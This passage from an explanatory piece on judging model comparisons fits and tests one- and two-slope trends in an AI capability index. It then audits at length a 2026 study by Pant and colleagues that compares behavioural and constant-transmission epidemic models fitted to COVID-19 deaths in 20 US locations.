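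The two-slope model had a slope of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. It had the lower AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4), but this was only moderate evidence. With 17 data points, the small-sample correction in AICc reduces its AIC lead from 5.2 to about 1.6. Epoch AI also picked the break from 5,000 candidate dates, which gives the model more freedom than an ordinary parameter does. The 90% interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

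The single line through the same 17 records rises by 10.9 points a year. Extending both models gives forecasts that can be compared with the records Epoch AI published in September 2026:

| Date and model | Score | One slope | Two slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.7 |
| 5 March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.9 |
| 23 April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 155.5 | 160.9 |
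| 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 156.9 | 162.9 |

The two-slope forecast was closer every time. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 166, more than the single line predicts even for the end of 2026. Epoch AI sometimes revises old scores, but the recent record-holders' scores mostly changed by about a point or less between these two publications, too little to change the result.

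The new scores are good evidence that progress sped up, but they don't show why. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested eight curves on held-back data. The curve that described this index best used one line for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and another for all other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well. Developers had begun using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) within the same few months, so a single change of slope can't show which was responsible. On one of Epoch AI's other three measures, a set of unusual programming tasks, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

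### Finding data that separate the explanations

An epidemic forecaster can look for a new period in which the rival mechanisms predict different outcomes. Before the next wave, the forecaster fits each model to the first wave, fixes the parameters and runs all the models forward. If the voluntary-caution model predicts a second wave in July and the seasonality model predicts one in November, the summer death counts will distinguish between them far better than more fitting to the first wave. A new variant could raise transmission under any of the explanations, so the forecaster may need to re-estimate β0 from early data in the new wave, and should then do so for every model.

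New places are most useful if factors that occurred together in the original data occur separately there. A region where the wave peaked in a different season helps to separate the effect of caution from that of the weather. A region where the government imposed few rules helps to separate the effect of caution from that of lockdowns, although its people may differ in other ways. The strength of the response will probably vary between places, but the more general prediction, that transmission recovers as deaths fall, should still hold.

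Interventions can separate mechanisms that data on deaths alone cannot. In the earlier example, suppose a court strikes down the state's restrictions on a fixed date, while deaths are still at 32 a day. Each case would then infect about 1.4 others if most of the response had been voluntary, and about 3.6 if most of it had come from the rules. The test is much weaker if a government lifts its rules because deaths are falling, since voluntary caution would be easing at the same time. Comparing the state with a neighbour that kept its rules would help exclude a change in the weather or the virus as the cause.

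Forecasters can protect all of these tests from later adjustment by registering their predictions, models, parameter values and planned analysis in a date-stamped public archive before the outcome is known. For the court ruling, the registration could read: "Two weeks after the restrictions end, the voluntary-caution model predicts 1.2 to 1.6 new infections per case and the government-rules model predicts more than 3. A value between 2 and 2.8 counts against both. If testing falls by more than half, we will use hospital admissions instead of cases."

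## Judging a finished comparison: behavioural models and COVID-19 deaths in 20 US locations

The epidemic equations in the running example come from a study that Pant and colleagues published in September 2026. It is a good case to audit because its comparison is cleaner than most, but its conclusions go well beyond the fit. Pant and colleagues conclude that models without behavioural feedback underestimate how contagious a disease is and overestimate how many people it will infect.

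They fitted four models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from 1 March to 1 July 2020. The baseline holds transmission constant. Each of the other three adds one parameter, ζ, the strength of people's response to deaths. One uses the exponential rule of the earlier examples, and the others use

rational: β(t) = β0/(1 + ζδI)

mixed: β(t) = β0·exp(−ζδI)/(1 + ζδI)

For the same ζ and the same number of deaths, the mixed rule reduces transmission most and the rational rule least. All four models assume a latent period of 3 days and an infectious period of 10 days. For each location, Pant and colleagues estimated R0, the share of people infectious at the start and the death rate δ. For the behavioural models, they also estimated ζ. They fitted the models to seven-day averages of daily deaths using approximate Bayesian computation (ABC).

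### Better fit, higher R0 and smaller epidemics

The mixed model had a lower median error than the baseline in 18 of the 20 locations, and the Bayes factors favoured it in the same 18. The exponential and rational models also beat the baseline in at least 18. These are some of the results for the mixed model:

| Location | Baseline error | Mixed model error | Bayes factor for the mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
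| District of Columbia | 17% | 12% | 11,551 |
| Rhode Island | 16% | 10% | 852 |
| Wisconsin | 50% | 24% | 105 |
| Ohio | 26% | 8% | 37 |
| New Jersey | 21% | 12% | 3.7 |
| Iowa | 12% | 13% | 0.51 |
| New York | 17% | 18% | 0.02 |

The errors are typical misses as a percentage of typical daily deaths (the square root of the study's normalised squared error).

In all 20 locations, the baseline gave a lower R0 than the mixed model and a larger final epidemic size, which is the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. The mixed model's median R0 was 0.15 to 2.67 higher, with a median gap of 1.26. Its final size was 0.64 to 7.87 percentage points smaller, with a median gap of 2.96.

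The behavioural model has a higher R0 than the baseline because its transmission rate can start high and then fall in response to deaths. Both models are fitted to a fast rise in deaths and a slow decline, but the baseline has only one transmission rate for both, so its fitted rate is a compromise.

Pant and colleagues checked these biases on artificial death records, which they generated from the behavioural models using parameters calibrated to Massachusetts and several values of ζ. They then fitted both the baseline and the model that had generated the data. The behavioural model recovered the true R0 and final size. The baseline's R0 was too low and its final size too high, and both errors grew as ζ increased. As they point out, the behavioural model was bound to do better on data it had generated. The purpose was to learn what a constant transmission rate gets wrong when people respond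 to deaths, and the experiments show this well for these equations.

The tests with artificial noise don't show how reliable the method is in a small state, because the noise had a standard deviation of only 2.5% of peak deaths. At a peak of 10 deaths a day, Poisson scatter alone has a standard deviation of 32% of the peak.

### A fair baseline and uneven Bayes factors

The baseline is the right one for isolating the effect of ζ, because Pant and colleagues used the behavioural model with ζ = 0 and refitted it in every location, with the same fixed periods and the same priors for the shared parameters. Hong and colleagues did no such refitting in their four-state comparison. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that an extra parameter gives a model more freedom, so a better fit is "not unexpected". The study reports the median error over many plausible settings, and only the error at the best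 setting is guaranteed not to rise when a parameter is added, so the results for New York and Iowa don't contradict this.

The Bayes factors are harder to trust. At each stage, the method kept a total of 1,000 simulated epidemics across the two models. Rhode Island's Bayes factor of 852 gives the baseline a probability of about 0.0012, roughly the weight of one average simulation. The District of Columbia's Bayes factor of 11,551 gives it a probability of 0.00009, less than a tenth of that weight. Repeating the calculation could easily change such figures by a factor of several. The evidence in the District of Columbia favours the behavioural model, but the exact Bayes factor has little meaning.

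The Bayes factors also don't track the improvement in fit. Ohio's error fell by more than two thirds and its Bayes factor is 37, while the District of Columbia's error fell by less than a third. Pant and colleagues list Rhode Island among the places where both models achieved similar fits, yet the evidence there counts as "very strong" on their scale. One likely reason is that they took each Bayes factor from the stage at which that location's results had settled, so the tolerance for accepting a run could differ between locations.

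The prior on ζ, which takes no account of population, also puts large states at a disadvantage. In New York the effect is large. Under the mixed rule, a strong response stops an epidemic before deaths rise far, and the equations imply that

daily deaths ≤ 0.206·R0/ζ

The prior allows R0 up to 6 and ζ up to 0.05. With both at their maximum, deaths cannot exceed about 25 a day. New York reported more than 700 a day at its peak, which requires ζ to be below about 0.0018. That is 3.5% of the prior's range, and the other 96.5% lowers the behavioural model's Bayes factor regardless of how New Yorkers behaved. Limiting the prior to values that could produce the observed peak would raise New York's Bayes factor from 0.02 to roughly 0.6, close to a tie. The same correction would strengthen the case for the behavioural model in other states with many deaths, such as New Jersey.

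Pant and colleagues explain the New York result differently. Deaths there rose and fell almost symmetrically, without the slow decline that a strong response produces in their models, although other research documents large changes in behaviour there. Both explanations may be partly right. But if the behavioural model has no advantage in a place where people clearly changed their behaviour, its advantage elsewhere may come from fitting the slow decline in deaths rather than from capturing behaviour. Pant and colleagues accept that a sharp decline could mean either a weak response or a very fast one, and that data on deaths alone can't distinguish them.

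Smoothing matters less here than it would in a likelihood, because the ABC tolerance determines how strongly the data can favour one model over the other. A reader could get a more interpretable Bayes factor by fitting both models to the 17 full weekly totals with a negative binomial likelihood.

The smoothed data also allow a rough check of whether either model fits well. If deaths followed a Poisson distribution, even a perfect curve would have a normalised squared error of about 1/(7m), where m is average daily deaths, weighted towards the days with most deaths. For m = 35, a plausible figure for Ohio, this minimum is 0.004. The behavioural model's error in Ohio is close to the minimum, at 0.0058, while the baseline's is far above it, at 0.0685. In New York the minimum would be below 0.001, but both models have errors of about 0.03. Neither describes New York's deaths adequately, so the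 Bayes factor between them matters little there.

### No forecasts and no flexible rival

Pant and colleagues fitted the models to all 123 days, leaving no data for testing forecasts. They cite earlier studies in which behavioural models forecast well, but their own results don't show whether ζ would have improved a forecast in any of the 20 locations. A rolling-origin test from late April onwards, with persistence as a third model, would help answer that.

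Both models would probably fail a longer test. They assume that immunity never fades and that people respond only to current deaths, so once the first wave has passed, they can't produce a larger one unless something else changes. Wisconsin's daily deaths were several times higher in late 2020 than in the spring. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that their single-wave framework doesn't capture such a resurgence, which limits how far the fits can be extended.

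The study also includes no model in which transmission changes independently of deaths, such as one with a drop on an estimated date or a flexible curve over time. Pant and colleagues say that the feedback in their models combines voluntary caution with compliance with government rules, and that data on deaths can't separate the two. The better fit is therefore evidence that transmission fell and partly recovered, but it doesn't show that deaths drove those changes.

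A flexible alternative model would also help check the R0 estimate. In *Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic*, the behavioural model, the flexible curve and the model with a fixed intervention date all put the initial reproduction number for the 1995 Ebola outbreak between 1.9 and 2.1. If the behavioural and flexible models also gave similar estimates for COVID-19, the higher R0 would result from letting transmission vary, whether or not behaviour caused the variation.

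### Which locations the result covers

Pant and colleagues started with 51 locations, the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and excluded 31. They dropped places with fewer than 50 deaths in total or a peak below 10 a day. They also dropped those where deaths peaked within the last 21 days of the period, or where deaths in the final two weeks averaged more than 40% of the peak. They excluded Colorado because a reporting change had created a false spike.

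These rules use only the death counts, so they don't directly select places where the behavioural model does better. They do exclude some of the most interesting cases. Joshua Weitz and colleagues argued in 2020 that awareness of deaths can turn epidemic peaks into plateaus, which a model with a constant transmission rate has great difficulty producing, so states where deaths levelled off after the peak might have favoured the behavioural model even more strongly. A state where deaths were still climbing at the end of June might have been a poor fit for both models. The behavioural model's 18 wins out of 20 apply to places with one clear wave, and those waves came in the same spring, so the 20 locations are far from independent tests.

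The selection rules evidently changed during the project. In a preprint from December 2025, Pant and colleagues used 30 locations, and the behavioural models won in at least 28. They call their criteria pre-specified in the published version, but this doesn't mean they chose the final 20 locations before seeing any results. The change doesn't seem to have helped their case, since the behavioural models' success rate went from at least 93% to at least 90%. In the preprint, they also found the same direction of bias in R0 in all 30 locations.

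An appendix to the published study compares the models in all 51 locations, separately for each behavioural rule. Pant and colleagues advise caution with the estimates for the 31 excluded places, which is reasonable for R0, but a reader comparing fit should look at those places first, sorted by reason for exclusion. A worse fit from the behavioural models would mean little in places with hardly any deaths, but it would be evidence against the proposed mechanism in places with a long plateau.

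### Why all 20 locations agree on R0

The behavioural model's higher R0 in all 20 locations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's structure almost guarantees that direction. The parameter ζ can't be negative. If people in some state ignored deaths completely, noise and the prior would still give the model a positive average ζ, and it would then usually need a higher R0 to match the same early growth. R0 was higher even in New York and Iowa, where the Bayes factor favoured the baseline.

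The size of the gap between the two models is more informative than its direction. To judge the size, a forecaster could simulate deaths with ζ = 0, meaning people don't respond to deaths, then fit both models and record the gap. A second set of simulations, in which transmission drops on a fixed date, would show how large a gap appears when something other than deaths causes the drop.

Independent simulations support the direction of the bias when behaviour really changes. *Effects of adaptive protective behavior on the dynamics of sexually transmitted infections* (2015) compared a model in which people adapt their behaviour with one with fixed contacts. The true R0 was 1.2, but the fixed-contact model estimated it at 1.03. In the simulated epidemics of Ward and colleagues, models without behaviour estimated R0 at about 1 because they averaged a brief rise in cases with a longer decline.

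Even if the direction is right, the values depend on the fixed periods. If infections initially grow at a rate r per day, the SEIRD equations give approximately

R0 = (1 + r/σ)·(1 + r/γ)

With r = 0.15 and the study's periods of 3 and 10 days, R0 is 3.6. Shortening the infectious period from 10 days to 5 lowers R0 to 2.5 for the same growth. Korolev (2021), in *Identification and estimation of the SEIRD epidemic model for COVID-19*, found that plausible choices for the two periods moved the US estimate from under 5 to about 17, with almost no change in fit. Pant and colleagues used the same periods in every model, so the comparison is fair, but the gap of 1.26 would change with different periods. They say they have not explored this sensitivity.

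### What the final-size theorem proves

Pant and colleagues also prove that if a behavioural model and the baseline have the same R0, the behavioural model's final size can't be larger. The argument is short. Let a be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, and suppose nearly everyone is susceptible at the start. The equation for susceptible people gives

ln(1 − a) = −(1/N)·∫ β(t)·I dt

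The response can only lower transmission, so β(t) ≤ β0. Infectious people leave their group at rate γ + δ, so the integral of I over the whole epidemic is aN/(γ + δ). Together these give

ln(1 − a) + R0·a ≥ 0

For the baseline, the left side is zero. As *a* increases from zero, the left side rises, then falls back to zero at the baseline's final size, and is negative beyond it. The behavioural model's final size therefore cannot exceed the baseline's.

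The proof is sound, but it assumes only that the transmission rate never exceeds β0. A lockdown or a warm summer that lowers transmission also meets this condition, so the theorem is no more evidence for a response to deaths than for either of them.

The theorem also doesn't imply the result in the 20 locations, because the fitted models have different values of R0. *Epidemics with Behavior* (2021) analyses a similar model and finds two opposing effects. At a given transmission rate, distancing makes the final size of the epidemic smaller, but the final size still grows as the transmission rate rises. The behavioural fits have both distancing and a higher transmission rate, and the theorem covers only the effect of distancing.

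Suppose the baseline has an R0 of 2, which gives a final size of 80%. With the median gap, the behavioural model's R0 is 3.26. The theorem then limits its final size to at most 96%, which is what a baseline with R0 = 3.26 would reach. Its final size must also be at least 69%, because people return to their normal contacts as deaths disappear and the epidemic can't end for good until the susceptible share is below 1/R0. The behavioural model could therefore predict either a smaller or a larger epidemic than the baseline's 80%.

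For a less contagious disease, the same gap would reverse the result. If the baseline's R0 is 1.5, its final size is 58%. A behavioural model with an R0 of 2.76 would infect at least 64%, so the baseline would underestimate both R0 and the final size. In a more extreme case from Ward and colleagues' simulations, the models without behaviour estimated R0 to be near 1, so the epidemics they generated infected fewer than 10 people on average, far fewer than the true epidemics.

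Pant and colleagues observed the combination of a low R0 and a large final size in 20 sets of fits and in their own simulations, and the theorem explains only part of it. They therefore overstate their case when they call it an "inevitable mathematical consequence" of ignoring behaviour.

### Whether deaths can determine epidemic size

A more serious problem is that the study infers the number of infections from deaths while also estimating the death rate. Deaths per day are δI, so halving the death rate δ and doubling the number of infectious people I changes neither deaths nor the behavioural response, which also depends on δI. As long as nearly everyone is susceptible, the data can't distinguish the two cases.

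Korolev gives an example of two epidemics with an R0 of 5. In the first, 1% of infected people die and health agencies report 20% of cases. In the second, twice as many people are infected from the start, 0.5% die and agencies report 10% of cases. The two epidemics have indistinguishable deaths and reported cases over 60 days, but the first eventually kills about twice as many people.

The upper limit of the study's prior for δ is 10,000 times the lower limit, which puts the chance that an infected person dies anywhere from 0.001% to about 9%. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a parameter's uncertainty by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between its interval's upper and lower limits, so a tenfold range scores 1 and this prior scores 4. A reader would want this score for δ after fitting, but a low score wouldn't guarantee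 that the interval contains the true value. In their simulations, which included an SEIRD model fitted to deaths, estimating more parameters together generally widened the intervals, and some narrow intervals missed the true value.

The data can narrow δ only once susceptible people become scarce, because doubling the infections then uses them up faster. In effect, the models estimate the number of infections from the shape of the decline. In the baseline, only immunity can end a wave, so it must account for the whole decline. In the behavioural model, caution accounts for part of the slowdown, which explains the smaller final sizes.

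But the behavioural model also requires many infections. Under the mixed rule with an R0 of 3, if almost everyone is still susceptible at the peak, the response has reduced transmission to about a third of β0 by then. By the time deaths have fallen to 40% of the peak, people have relaxed and transmission has risen to about 63% of β0, enough for each case to infect 1.9 others in a fully susceptible population. Deaths can keep falling only if about 47% of people have already been infected. A weaker response would require even more infections.

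This calculation is relevant to every location, because the selection rules kept only places where deaths had fallen to 40% of the peak or less by the end of June. The prior kept the baseline's R0 above 1.2, and in at least half the locations the behavioural model's R0 was higher than the baseline's by at least 1.26. The behavioural model's R0 was therefore at least 2.46 in those locations, which implies a final size of 59% or more.

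Antibody surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the summer of 2020 found evidence of past infection in fewer than 10% of people in most states. Antibodies fade, so the surveys missed some infections, but too few to explain the gap between the surveys and the models' estimates. Something other than immunity, such as continued caution, government rules or the season, must have kept deaths falling in May and June. The behavioural model's smaller final size is probably more accurate than the baseline's, but both estimates are far too high, so the difference of 3 percentage points is not a practical improvement for a health agency.

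Adding case counts would help in principle. *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.j1* shows that perfect records of both new infections and deaths determine every parameter of an SEIR model with mortality. But in 2020, limited testing missed most infections. Pant, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving parameter uncertainty in SIR models through population-level serological surveillance*, show that case counts can't separate the transmission rate from an unknown share of infections detected. In their simulations, a single antibody survey solved this problem by establishing how many people had been infected by a given date. The most informative next step for this study would be to require both the baseline and the behavioural model to match such a survey, which might mean that both have to include another reason for the decline.

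### Claims, evidence and further tests

Surveys of behaviour could test the mechanism separately. Urmi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Population-level Changes in Human Behavior during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, analysed 431,211 US survey responses from April 2020 to June 2022. Preventive behaviour declined gradually but increased when deaths were high, which supports the general idea that people respond to deaths. A stronger test would compare each state's estimated reduction in transmission with that state's survey answers, though the surveys began too late to record how people behaved before the first wave.

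| Claim | Evidence in the study | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The behavioural model fits first-wave deaths better than constant transmission | Lower median error in 18 of 20 locations | Fit weekly totals by likelihood, with ζ scaled to population |
| A response to deaths explains the better fit | The fit itself, which has other possible causes | Add a flexible curve and placebo series, and compare with the surveys of Urmi and colleagues |
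| Ignoring behaviour gives too low an R0 | Lower in all 20 locations and in simulations with feedback | Simulate with ζ = 0 and with a fixed-date drop, and vary the fixed periods |
| Ignoring behaviour gives too large a final size | Larger in all 20 locations and in simulations, plus a theorem for equal R0 | Make both models match antibody surveys |
| The behavioural model forecasts better | None | Rolling forecasts against the refitted baseline and persistence |
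| The findings hold across the United States | 20 locations with one clear wave, and an appendix covering all 51 | Count wins by reason for exclusion, then test later waves |
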